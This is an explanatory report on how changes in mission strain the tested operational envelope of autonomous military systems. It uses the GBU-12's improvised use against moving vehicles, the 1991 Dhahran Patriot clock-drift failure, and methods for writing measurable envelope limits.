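# Mission Evolution and the Operational Envelope in Testing Autonomous Military Systems

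## Mission evolution and the operational envelope

Mission evolution is a change in what a military system does, where it does it or against whom, after its buyers have set its requirements. Armed forces often buy a machine for one war and use it in the next, or find during a campaign that a weapon can do a job nobody considered when designing it. But testers chose the targets, weather, terrain and opponents for the original job, so their results hold for those conditions and perhaps for similar ones.

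When older equipment was used in new conditions, its operators did much of the adapting. A driver who arrives in a country where traffic keeps to the left, for example, is nervous for a day and then adjusts. An autonomous system carries out a delegated task without outside control, so its own sensors and software must handle the new conditions.

### Basic terms

The operational envelope is the set of conditions and tasks that people expect a system to handle. For example, a driverless truck's envelope might include carrying supplies between depots on paved roads, by day or night, in rain but not snow, at speeds up to 60 km/h. Sending the same truck to fetch wounded soldiers would be mission evolution, even on the same roads in the same weather.

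US acquisition rules use a similar term, "operational environment." Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide to one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, defines it as a set of conditions that users and independent operational testers select together to represent how the users want to employ the system. They choose these conditions at a particular time, so the set covers only the uses they can foresee then.

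The tested envelope is the part of the operational envelope for which test evidence exists. If testers drove the truck by day and night but only in dry weather, rain is in its operational envelope but not in its tested envelope. Some gap always remains because weather, terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions can combine in too many ways to test them all. For an autonomous system, the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

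Developmental testing is done while a system is being developed, to find faults and check that it meets its requirements. For example, a test might check whether a truck stops within the required distance when a crate falls in front of it. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide to large weapons purchases, calls for testing that stresses a system to at least the limits of its stated mission profile and, for some systems, beyond normal operating limits. Results from beyond those limits can be useful later if the mission shifts toward those conditions.

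In operational testing, representative users try the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for its mission. A transport company might run the truck through a two-week exercise, with its own tired soldiers doing the loading. In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees this testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the office's mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Independence does not help much with mission evolution, because both kinds of testing take their conditions from a mission described beforehand. The truck could pass both without producing any evidence about wounded passengers.

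An envelope also exists at four levels. In an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, the GPS receiver is a component. The navigation unit, which combines that receiver with motion sensors and a computer, is a subsystem. The whole aircraft is the system. The aircraft, its ground station, the GPS satellites and the headquarters that receives its pictures form a system of systems, meaning separately built systems that must work together to carry out a mission. The maker of the receiver may have promised accuracy under an open sky with no interference, while the commander at headquarters expects pictures in all conditions, and the two may not realize that their assumptions differ.

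### The Pentagon's account

The Department of Defense published its guidebook in September 2025, mainly for government test teams. The guidebook is explicitly advice rather than a directive, and it covers mission evolution in about two pages as one of thirteen specific challenges in testing autonomous systems.

According to the department, a mission can move away from what was tested before the system reaches its users. As needs change during development, tests against the original requirements become "somewhat obsolete". There is usually enough time for this to happen, because designing a new weapon has traditionally taken up to ten years, as Peter reported in *US Air Force uses new guided bomb in Iraq* (2008). After delivery, operators change the mission further by inventing tactics or adopting a new concept of operations, which describes how users intend to employ a system. New enemy weapons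 and tactics, changes in friendly forces and their methods, and shifts in priorities drive these changes.

The Department of Defense adds that an autonomous system, in particular, may be the only workable answer to a new problem, in which case the objectives and conditions of its testing must change too. A commander in that position might deploy the system first and request the tests afterwards.

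Two risks follow. Forces may use a system in a new way that does not fit what it can reliably do, so that it performs badly or gives the enemy a weakness to exploit. Or the new use may be sound, but burdensome or outdated test procedures delay it and make it more expensive. More retesting reduces the first risk but increases the second. The department gives no figures for how often either occurs and no example of an autonomous system affected by either. Its warning is an inference from how people have used older equipment.

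Mission evolution affects everyone who designs, integrates, manages, evaluates or uses an autonomous military system, but the consequences differ by job. Testers may misstate the range of conditions in which the system works, or may have to retest it in a hurry for the new mission. When the new mission requires changes to the system, program managers may misunderstand the risks and trade-offs of improving, testing and fielding it. Commanders and operators may send the system where it is not viable. They may also leave it behind where it would have done well, a mistake that is easy to overlook because no system is lost.

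According to the Department of Defense, two circumstances make all of this harder. The first is an operational envelope that isn't clearly defined, so developers and users at the component, subsystem, system and system-of-systems levels expect different things of it. The guidebook gives little advice on how to define an envelope, even though much of its other advice depends on having one. The second is an incomplete record of the test conditions, the machine's configuration and the scenarios. Suppose the report on the supply truck says that it passed a night driving test but omits that the test track had street lamps. A later reader who wants to send the truck down an unlit road would be misled by that result, even if the envelope is clear and includes night driving.

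### The GBU-12 and moving vehicles

The department's historical example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb. Someone points a laser at the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose picks up the reflected light, and the bomb steers towards it. According to the department, the bomb's designers meant it for static targets such as buildings. Operators later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out techniques for doing so with the bomb they had.

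Independent accounts support the outline, although they refer to guided bombs in general rather than the GBU-12. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2002), an item on a military news site, describes pilots in Afghanistan learning to "lead" convoys travelling at 80 kilometres an hour or more by keeping the laser spot ahead of the vehicles. This compensated for a technology that was not made for such targets. At 80 km/h a truck covers about 22 metres every second, so it moves more than 600 metres during a thirty-second fall, and a bomb that steers towards the truck's current position will tend to land behind it.

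Peter, reporting from the war in Iraq six years later, confirms that most guided munitions were developed for stationary targets and that pilots improvised against moving ones, but he describes worse results than the department did. Pilots missed easily, and most of the bombs meant for vehicles had been designed for tanks, which are slower than the civilian cars and trucks that insurgents drove along back roads. Commanders often called off strikes because a miss might have killed bystanders, and the insurgents got away. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Lujan, an Air Force officer, told Peter that the number of targets lost for lack of a suitable weapon made one an urgent operational need. Boeing began work on a purpose-built bomb, the GBU-54, in early 2007 and delivered it 17 months later. An F-16 crew first used it in Iraq on 12 August 2008, against a moving truck.

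The department's story is true but incomplete. The crews' ingenuity only partly adapted the old weapon to the new task. Their adaptation was a stopgap until a weapon for that task arrived, and in the meantime they missed some attacks and abandoned others.

People can adapt quickly. In the 1991 Gulf War, when early air attacks on Iraq's Republican Guard met little success, US air commanders introduced six tactical innovations within one week, according to a study of the campaign by Andrews, an American colonel. One was "tank plinking", in which F-111 and F-15E aircraft destroyed tanks one at a time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tank Plinking* adds that these aircraft were ordinarily thought of as deep-strike fighters, and that the tanks were dug in. The mission therefore changed for the aircraft and their crews, while the laser-guided bombs were still used to hit stationary targets. Asking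 only whether "the equipment" has left its envelope misses that a system can take on a new mission while one of its parts keeps doing exactly what its makers intended.

The bomb's design relied on the target staying still, so crews had to compensate when attacking moving vehicles. They recognized that the target would move before the bomb arrived, estimated its speed and direction, chose the moment of release, and held the laser spot the right distance in front of it. They called off the attack when it looked too dangerous to people nearby. After landing, the crews talked to each other, and the next attempt was better. A test report on the bomb would not have mentioned any of this work by the crews.

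An autonomous system sent on the same mission would need all of those abilities in its software, including the less obvious ones of detecting that the situation differs from the one it was built for and declining to act. According to the Department of Defense, testers will probably have to prove that an adaptation works, because no human operator will be continuously present.

Software has already taken over one part of the crew's skill. *F-35C targeting system guides weapon to moving target* (Ball, 2017) describes a developmental test in which an F-35C fighter dropped a GBU-12 bomb on a small pickup truck over a range in the California desert. New software compared the truck's speed and direction with the aircraft's height and speed, and delayed the release until the bomb had enough energy to reach where the truck would be. F-35 pilots with earlier software had only rules of thumb for such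 attacks. An engineer on the test told Ball that the pilot now doesn't "have to think about how fast the target's going". The bomb was already a proven weapon. The test force was checking the aircraft's targeting system, because that system now made a judgement the pilot used to make.

The software computed only the moment of release. Holding the laser spot in front of the target, which StrategyPage calls the key to the technique, is a separate job. The test was also undemanding, because the pickup rode on a trailer behind a driverless tow vehicle that repeated a prerecorded route. This sensibly kept people out of the danger zone and saved money, but the release could not provide evidence about performance against a driver who brakes or turns off the road when he hears an aircraft.

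The new task eventually got a formal requirement and operational tests. According to DOT&E's *Direct Attack Moving Target Capability (DAMTC)*, the US Navy set up a dedicated program for attacking moving targets in February 2010 and chose an existing bomb with both laser and satellite guidance. Although the bomb already existed, a new lens on its laser sensor required some further developmental testing. In the operational tests, which ran from November 2011 to April 2012, Navy crews dropped 22 weapons, 18 at moving targets and 4 at stationary ones. These tests came almost ten years after the report of pilots leading convoys in Afghanistan. For nearly six of those years, until the GBU-54 went into use in Iraq, crews relied largely on skill to attack moving targets with weapons made for other targets. An autonomous system could not have done the same unless its software already had that skill.

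### A new task, a new place, a new move by the enemy

The Department of Defense gives two examples of mission evolution in autonomous systems. One is an aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. Commanders now want to use it for the same task in a high-intensity conflict where GPS is unavailable. The other is a ground vehicle designed for US roads with full pavement markings. A new mission takes it to the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the opposite side, or onto roads with no markings.

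The two road examples differ in how easily the vehicle can detect the problem. On an unmarked road, software that steers by painted lines loses its input, and a well-designed vehicle can at least detect the loss and stop. On a British road with clear lines, a vehicle designed to drive on the right can still see the lines and find a lane. Every internal check may come back normal while it drives into oncoming traffic, because its sensors may not detect that the rule about which side to drive on has changed.

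The department's list of causes groups together several changes that affect old test results differently. Using the bomb against a moving truck is a new task, which changes the definition of success. A thousand accurate hits on buildings are still evidence of whether the fins and the sensor work, but they do not measure whether the bomb can hit a moving target. In Iraq the standard also tightened, because a near miss that might have been acceptable against a column of tanks in open desert was not acceptable in a town.

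The vehicle in Britain has the same task as before, which is to get from one place to another without hitting anything, but its surroundings are new. That is usually the easiest change to test for, because the surroundings do not change in response to test results. Testers can inspect British roads, list what is different about them, and drive the vehicle there or in a simulation.

An adversary can deliberately change the conditions in which an autonomous system operates. A surveillance aircraft may have to do the same task without GPS, and in a war that is usually because somebody is jamming it by drowning the faint satellite signals in radio noise. Testers can set up a jammer of known power and measure how the aircraft copes, but the enemy can then use a stronger one, move it, or broadcast false signals that lead the aircraft astray without interrupting its reception. Each choice can depend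 on what the enemy has seen the aircraft do. "GPS-denied" therefore covers many conditions from which an opponent can choose, and test evidence about one of them can go out of date without any decision by the aircraft's owner.

Real cases mix these changes. The surveillance aircraft may also get a new task on arrival, such as following one moving vehicle instead of photographing an area. Changes in friendly forces can fall into more than one category, since a neighbouring unit's jammer alters the surroundings and a new way of sharing targets alters the task. Separating the parts of a mission change is still useful before deciding what to test. A team that treats an enemy jammer as a kind of bad weather will test under average conditions, although the enemy will be looking for the conditions that are worst for the system.

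## A change of mission in detail: the Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air defence unit guarding the nearby air base, did not fire at it. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the battery's computer had been running continuously for over 100 hours. By then a small timing error had grown so large that the system searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

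The Patriot's tracking was automatic, but it used no machine learning. The computer followed fixed rules that programmers had written about twenty years earlier. Crews could choose between automatic and manual control of the interceptor missiles, but the computer did the tracking either way.

### A mobile defence becomes a fixed one

Raytheon, the main contractor, designed the Patriot to protect forces in Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery was supposed to move often to avoid detection, so it would operate for only a few hours in one place. GAO found that in the Gulf, the Army generally put its batteries in permanent positions to defend bases and cities against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5. A battery that stayed in place did not have to switch off its computer every few hours to move, so the computer could run for days.

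Part of this change had been under way for years. *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003), a sympathetic history based on interviews with five senior managers, recounts that the original requirements included defence against short-range ballistic missiles. The Army dropped that requirement early because of cost and difficulty. The system that passed its operational tests in 1984 was purely an anti-aircraft weapon. Two upgrades then gave it some ability against ballistic missiles, and in a 1986 test a Patriot intercepted one.

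The engineers designed the upgrade to counter two newer Soviet missiles, the SS-21 and the SS-23. They had discounted the Scud because the Soviet Union was replacing it. But Iraq had bought Scuds and modified them to fly further, which also made them faster. According to Sherman, they flew at roughly 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second, compared with 1,600 to 1,800 for the missiles the upgrade was designed to counter. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the second upgrade had finished developmental testing but not operational testing. The Army had only three of the new interceptors, all set aside for those tests. It deployed the upgrade anyway and rushed more interceptors into production.

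The Army therefore knew that its targets had changed, and its engineers modified the software six times during the conflict to adapt it to what they were learning about Scuds. The change in running time received much less attention, perhaps because nobody had to decide on it; it followed from leaving the batteries where they were. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures, notes that nobody had rigorously validated the Patriot's software for such long periods of operation.

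### How the error grew

When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and set a window, called the range gate, around that position. It processed only the radar signals from inside the window. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it. If the window was empty, the system treated the first detection as a false alarm. This filter excluded irrelevant objects, but a bad prediction would also exclude a real missile.

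The computer made the prediction from the missile's last position, its velocity and the time that had passed. The system's clock counted tenths of a second from when it was switched on, so after one hour the count was 36,000. The software multiplied this count by one tenth to convert it to seconds.

One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary digits begin 0.000110011001100 and repeat forever. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did its arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the software cut the number off. Arnold's *The Patriot Missile Failure* (2000) works through what follows. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, and every tick of the clock added that much to the error. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3,600,000 times:

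3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The timing error grew in proportion to the running time. The table gives GAO's figures for the error and how far it shifted the window.

| Continuous running time | Clock count (tenths of a second) | Timing error (seconds) | Displacement of window (metres) | Displacement as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
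| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | about 250% |

Officials in the Army's Patriot Project Office, which was in charge of the system's software, told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the displacement reached 50%. The limit was therefore about 20 hours of operation, and Alpha Battery had run five times as long.

The distances in the table assume a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed given elsewhere in the same report, the displacement after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The higher speed fits Sherman's figures for the modified Scuds better, but the missile would have been far outside the window at either speed.

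This arithmetic is correct but does not explain why the system's running time affected tracking, as the computer scientist Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so it should not matter how long the system has been on. Suppose that two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours of running. If the software converts both clock readings in the same way, both are short by 0.34 seconds, and subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. The remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres.

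Skeel learned that the errors had stopped cancelling because programmers had changed the software for the new mission. To handle the speed of ballistic missiles, they had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer could then subtract an old, inaccurate reading from a new, accurate one. In the example, it would calculate an interval of 1.34 seconds instead of one second and place the window 687 metres too far along the missile's path.

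So the new mission contributed to the failure by keeping the computer running for days and by leading to a hurried modification that made the accumulated error matter. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) cites the commander of the US Patriot crews in Israel, who said that software changes made in two weeks during the war would normally have taken two years. The engineers tested their changes in simulation and with a live firing, but a short test would probably have missed this fault because the error is close to zero in a system that has just been switched on.

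### A warning without a number

The first evidence of the drift came from Israel. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Project Office received Israeli data indicating that the window had shifted by 20% after the system had run continuously for eight hours.

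Army officials told GAO that they had considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. This assumption had some basis, since crews usually shut their computers off briefly after several hours, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an article based on internal Army documents. But the officials apparently did not ask the battery crews in Saudi Arabia how long they were running their systems.

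The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software change was on its way. They did not define "very long" or give more detailed guidance because they presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

They already had the data to specify a number of hours. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20% after eight hours, which implies 50% after twenty, but according to GAO nobody used it to work out when the system would become ineffective. "Very long" might mean a day to someone who expects a Patriot to run for a few hours, but a crew that leaves its computer on for days might take it to mean weeks and carry on. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been clear to both.

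A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, and Saǧlam suggests that they could have restarted in turn so that only one was off at any time. But Alpha Battery last restarted on or shortly before 21 February, around the day of the warning. By GAO's figures, it passed the 20-hour limit more than three days before the Scud arrived.

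Cassettes containing the corrected software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh, the Saudi capital, on the 24th, but Saǧlam reports that they did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

Accounts of the warning differ. The Seattle Times reported that technicians sent no alert to operators in the field because they considered the problem minor. GAO later investigated, interviewing Project Office officials among others, and reported the message of 21 February. The message probably did go out, but the newspaper is right that the technicians thought the problem minor. In both accounts, crews did not learn how often to restart.

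*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the Dhahran failure to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. The chronology supports this, although the Army's own Project Office shared the contractors' mistaken assumptions about how crews used the system. Each group had information that the other needed. The Project Office knew that accuracy fell the longer the system ran, and the crew knew that its computer had been on for four days.

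The crew also had little chance of discovering the problem on its own. Pilots who missed a moving truck could see where the bomb fell and adjust their aim on the next attack. Patriot operators got no such feedback about a displaced window until a Scud came, and even then their screens did not show the missile. According to Saǧlam, the crew was expecting the Scud because a unit further forward had tracked it on its way to Dhahran.

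### Was it just a coding error?

One could object that this case has little to do with mission evolution, because the software contained a mistake and correct software would have worked for 100 hours or 1,000. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, identifies two design faults. The software represented time in a form unsuitable for the calculation, and it used the time since startup when it needed only the time between radar observations. Correcting either fault would have prevented the failure.

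The software was defective, as the objection says, but the defect did little harm within the running time that the developers assumed. After four hours the timing error was about 0.014 seconds, which displaced the window by about 27 metres, or 10%. Even after eight hours the displacement was well below the 50% at which tracking failed. The system was most likely to track a Scud in the centre of the window, so the displacement reduced performance somewhat, but the system could still track Scuds.

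The error mattered even less for the original mission. After eight hours the clock was off by 0.0275 seconds, and an aircraft at Mach 2 covers only about 18 metres in that time. Before the partial software change, the errors would have cancelled almost completely, if Skeel's account is correct.

Ladkin counts something as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. Both design faults he identifies pass this test, but so does the long running time. The Army's own review came close to the same conclusion about running time. In a June 1991 memo quoted by The Seattle Times, a general wrote that restarting the system would have made the faulty calculation less likely. The failure was a coding error, but that does not explain why code that was tolerable in one mission disabled the system in another.

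It is less clear whether the Patriot's written envelope included a limit on running time because, as Ladkin notes, GAO never says whether the system's requirements contained one. If they did, Alpha Battery exceeded it, and the warning should have repeated it. Otherwise, the limit was only an assumption among the people who maintained the software. The second possibility is more likely because the officials' explanations are all about what they assumed or presumed.

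The cause itself is also somewhat uncertain, because Alpha Battery had no data recorder. Army investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know for sure. GAO was more confident after examining the relevant programs and machine instructions. Neither the Army nor GAO could show that a working battery would have saved the soldiers. Saǧlam cites another GAO review, which found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements during the war.

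Dhahran is also an unusually simple case. When crews began using the GBU-12 against trucks, it was the wrong bomb for the job but had no defect. The Patriot had a specific mistake that a careful programmer could have found without knowing anything about Scuds or Saudi Arabia. Testers could also have found it by leaving the modified system on for a few days and then having it track a simulated missile, but the Army ran an endurance test only after the attack.

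## Writing the operational envelope down

A written limit on the Patriot's running time would have given testers a reason to run the system for that long, and the crew at Dhahran a reason to restart it. Running time is easy to overlook when an operational envelope is described in terms of places, targets and weather. A checklist makes such omissions less likely. It should cover at least the task, the terrain, the weather, the signals the system depends on, the duration, nearby people and vehicles, and what an adversary might do.

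The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives a more detailed list, although in a passage about test coverage rather than requirements. It lists ten weather factors, including humidity and the angle of the sun. Background clutter includes wildlife, bystanders and radio traffic.

### Limits, exclusions and assumptions

Each dimension needs a measurable limit, so that two people with the right instrument would agree on whether the system is inside it. "Good weather" fails this test. "Wind up to 25 knots" nearly passes, but it should also specify where to measure the wind, which is usually stronger at flying height than at the runway. Each limit also needs a standard of performance. A driverless supply truck that slows to walking pace in heavy rain is still operating, but it may be too slow to be useful.

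Comparisons with people make poor standards. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a system that must detect targets "as well as humans". This doesn't specify whether the system must match the best person or the average one, or whether its peak or average performance counts. The guidebook also says testers should check that they can afford to test a requirement. Small changes in conditions can greatly change how an AI component performs, so even a short requirement may need a very large number of tests.

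Writers should list the conditions that the envelope excludes. If the truck's envelope doesn't mention snow, a reader can't tell whether the writers ruled snow out or never thought of it. If they do rule it out, they should state what the truck must do if it starts to snow halfway through a journey. They should also state whether the truck can operate at all of its limits at once. A truck might stop in time at 60 km/h on a dry road, and at 30 km/h in a downpour, but not at 60 km/h in a downpour.

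The hardest part is recording what nobody thinks to mention. According to the Department of Defense, people traditionally write a concept of operations for human readers and leave out many assumptions that readers will infer correctly. The designers and testers of an autonomous system need these assumptions in writing. For example, a soldier doesn't need to be told not to drive over a fire hose, or that a road sign lying in a ditch no longer applies. One way to find the missing assumptions is to draw the task as a storyboard and go through it with experienced operators, a technique the department recommends and calls operational modeling. Drivers can then point out the steps they take without thinking.

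The department also warns against the opposite mistake of writing the human way of doing a job into the requirement. A requirement to "check the mirrors" makes no sense for a truck with cameras on every side. Its users need the truck to notice when another vehicle is overtaking it.

### The robot arm

Even a simple behaviour is difficult to specify. The Department of Defense imagines a team of engineers writing a requirement for a robot arm that must avoid objects in its workspace while picking up a tool. The engineers are not specialists in autonomy, and they tend to make one of two mistakes.

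Engineers may write too much detail. "The arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with "the arm shall grasp the tool", because the tool is an object. Forbidding contact only with listed objects leaves a loophole, since no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Engineers may also remove every statement about the arm's behaviour as untestable or too vague. Only a general aim then remains, and the designer cannot tell from it what the arm has to do.

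The department advises specifying what the system should do rather than how, defining which decisions belong to it, and checking the requirements for conflicts. For the arm, the main decision is what it may touch, so a better requirement might allow it to touch the named tool with its gripper only and to come no closer than five centimetres to anything else. Unfamiliar objects would then be off limits without anyone having to list them. Testers could put such objects in the workspace and measure how close the arm came to them.

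But this version also fails if the tool is lying on a bench, because the gripper cannot reach it while staying five centimetres from the bench. The engineers would need to add another exception for the surface under the tool, then check for conflicts again.

### Five envelopes for one machine

People with different jobs can mean different things by a system's envelope. Buyers specify the envelope they require, and engineers design for one that may be larger or smaller. Testers collect evidence about part of it, a commander authorizes certain uses, and operators then use the system in whatever conditions they meet. The table shows how each pair of these envelopes could differ for the supply truck.

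| Pair | How they might differ |
|---|---|
| Required and designed for | Buyers ask for 60 km/h, but the cameras cannot see far enough ahead to stop from that speed. |
| Required and tested | Buyers ask for driving in rain, but it stays dry throughout the tests. |
| Required and authorized | Buyers ask for night driving, but the commander allows only daytime trips at first. |
| Required and used | A unit sends the truck to fetch wounded soldiers, which no requirement mentions. |
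| Designed for and tested | Engineers make the sensors work in fog, but testers never try them in fog. |
| Designed for and authorized | A headquarters approves gravel roads without knowing that the steering software relies on painted lines. |
| Designed for and used | Engineers assume a restart every day, but a unit leaves the computer on for a week. |
| Tested and authorized | A commander approves trips in rain on the strength of dry-weather results. |
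| Tested and used | Testers drive at night on a lit track, and the unit drives on unlit roads. |
| Authorized and used | Orders limit the truck to 40 km/h near villages, but a unit that is running late raises the setting. |

Several of these gaps existed at Dhahran, where the Army had authorized an upgrade before its operational testing and the crew ran the computer for far longer than the engineers had assumed. Whether the battery was inside its envelope therefore depends on which envelope one means.

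The distinction also helps determine what to do when a mission changes. If the design covers the new use but the tests don't, the system needs more testing. If the design doesn't cover it, engineers have to change the system, because more testing will only confirm the problem. If both cover it, the commander may only need to extend the authorization.

### Gaps in the official definitions

The Department of Defense warns about unclear operational envelopes, but its autonomy guidebook does not define the term in its glossary and uses it in different senses. In one passage, the envelope consists of environmental limits on a machine's actions. In another, it is something that testers discover, and in the passage on mission evolution it belongs to the mission. The closest the guidebook comes to a definition is in its discussion of test coverage, which describes an "expected envelope of operation"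 made up of input conditions and their combinations. That definition is workable, but the guidebook then calls the same envelope the "performance envelope".

A second gap is in a large table that matches methods to challenges. The table links the writing of requirements to the challenges of requirements themselves, safety, teamwork between people and machines, and integration with other systems, but not to mission evolution. Apart from a general process that the department recommends for every challenge, the methods it lists for mission evolution are ways of testing, recording, monitoring or arguing from evidence. The guidebook's advice on requirements would help with mission evolution, since it includes documenting the assumed operational constraints and leaving room for change, but a program manager who looks up that challenge in the table will not find this advice.

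The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, is better in one respect, because it makes the work mandatory. Test organizations must "define the operational space" and collect evidence and reasoning about performance across all of it. Their plans must also allow for conditions that could push a system outside its "quantified bounds", which means someone has to quantify those bounds. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope.

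However, the manual's glossary does not define the operational space or the "operating" and "performance" envelopes that the manual mentions. The manual also puts the duty to define the space in its rules for carrying out tests. If nobody defines the space before testing, engineers will have made most of their design choices without it.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems has no glossary entry for the envelope either. But it defines regression testing as repeating earlier tests after a change in either the design or the "mission environment". By this definition, moving an aircraft to a region with GPS jamming is a reason to retest it even if its software hasn't changed. The autonomy guidebook, published seven months later, defines regression testing as a kind of software testing and does not mention the mission.

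### The surveillance aircraft

Suppose the written envelope for the surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS allows GPS outages of up to 60 seconds, wind of up to 25 knots, visibility above 3 km and flights of up to 6 hours. These figures are invented. In the new conflict, the enemy jams GPS.

| Dimension | Written limit | In the new conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Surveillance | Surveillance | Holds |
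| Terrain | None | Not yet known | Missing |
| Weather | Wind up to 25 knots, visibility above 3 km | Depends on the region and season; smoke could reduce visibility | Needs checking |
| Signals | GPS outages up to 60 seconds | Outages can last as long as the enemy keeps jamming | Broken |
| Duration | Flights up to 6 hours | The same, unless the base is further away | Probably holds |
| Other actors | None | More aircraft, friendly and hostile | Missing |
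| Adversary action | None | Jamming, false signals, air defences | Missing |

The new mission definitely violates only one of the four numerical limits, but the conditions missing from the envelope are at least as serious a problem. Omitting them did little harm in a low-intensity conflict, where the writers could assume quiet airspace and an enemy without jammers or missiles. Someone who compared the new mission with the numerical limits alone might conclude that most of the envelope still applied and that the aircraft needed only a better way to navigate.

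The GPS line also has a loophole. If the enemy broadcasts false signals, the receiver continues to report a position, so there is no outage, and the aircraft could fly many kilometres off course without breaking any written limit. For ordinary outages, the line does not specify whether the 60 seconds apply to each outage or to the whole flight, so readers may interpret it differently.

One way to rewrite the line is to state the strength of the jamming at the aircraft's antenna. Naming a particular jammer would not be enough, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. With a clear line of sight, a 10-watt jammer 10 km away affects the receiver as much as a 1,000-watt jammer 100 km away, and the strength at the antenna covers both cases.

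The other way is to describe what the aircraft must achieve, such as flying for six hours without GPS while always keeping its position estimate accurate to within a stated distance. This is more demanding, but it doesn't depend on guessing which jammer the enemy will bring. The requirement would still need a separate line on false signals, because an aircraft that can navigate without GPS may keep using a GPS position that is wrong.

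### What driverless cars offer

The automated driving industry calls a written envelope an operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which an automated function is designed to work. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, includes the term, and the international standard ISO 34503 covers how to specify such a domain. For example, a company might limit its cars to certain streets, speeds below 50 km/h and dry weather.

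*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal to borrow this idea for military use. It reviews 240 documented testing practices to find out how much confidence testing can justify in agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and tools. It covers command and control, the work of directing forces, rather than aircraft or vehicles.

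The self-driving industry pairs each domain with behavioural competencies, which are things the car must demonstrably be able to do there. Testers then draw scenarios from the declared domain and measure how much of it they have covered. Without a declared domain, they could report running 5,000 tests but not what share of the conditions those tests covered.

The approach fits war less well, for two reasons that Richard and colleagues acknowledge. Weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to state in advance, while the conditions of a military operation are not. Military systems also have adversaries. If an enemy learns that an aircraft can tolerate only 60 seconds without GPS, it has a good reason to jam for longer. Excluding a condition can therefore make it more likely, which does not happen when a car company excludes snow. The document that lists the exclusions also becomes a secret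 that an enemy would want to steal.

A car outside its domain can also usually pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A commander in battle may also prefer a system that performs badly to one that withdraws.

Military test planners already use something similar, the mission profile. It describes a mission from beginning to end, including the events and conditions the system will meet and how long each phase lasts. It shows duration and sequence better than a list of conditions does. For example, it might show that the aircraft has to land in the dark after six hours in the air, when its batteries are low. But a profile describes only one planned mission. A profile for the original Patriot would have shown the system moving every few hours, so testers who followed it would have had no reason to run the system for four days. When the mission changes, planners need a new profile,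 whereas many lines in a list of limits may still apply.

### Narrow or broad

Buyers have reason to want a broad envelope, since they do not know where the next war will be, but nobody can test one. Suppose testers give each of the Department of Defense's ten weather factors three settings, such as low, medium and high. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Adding the department's eight terrain factors brings the total to 3¹⁸, about 387 million, without counting pedestrians or enemies. If the envelope excludes one setting of each factor, the total falls to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, almost 1,500 times fewer.

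Testers divide the conditions into groups that should produce similar behaviour and try examples from each, instead of testing every combination. This works only if they can draw the groups sensibly. Richard and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI system proposes to reassign two military units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is protecting the main attack, and the system would reassign it an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both as "reassigning a unit" and samples only one of them could miss the disastrous case.

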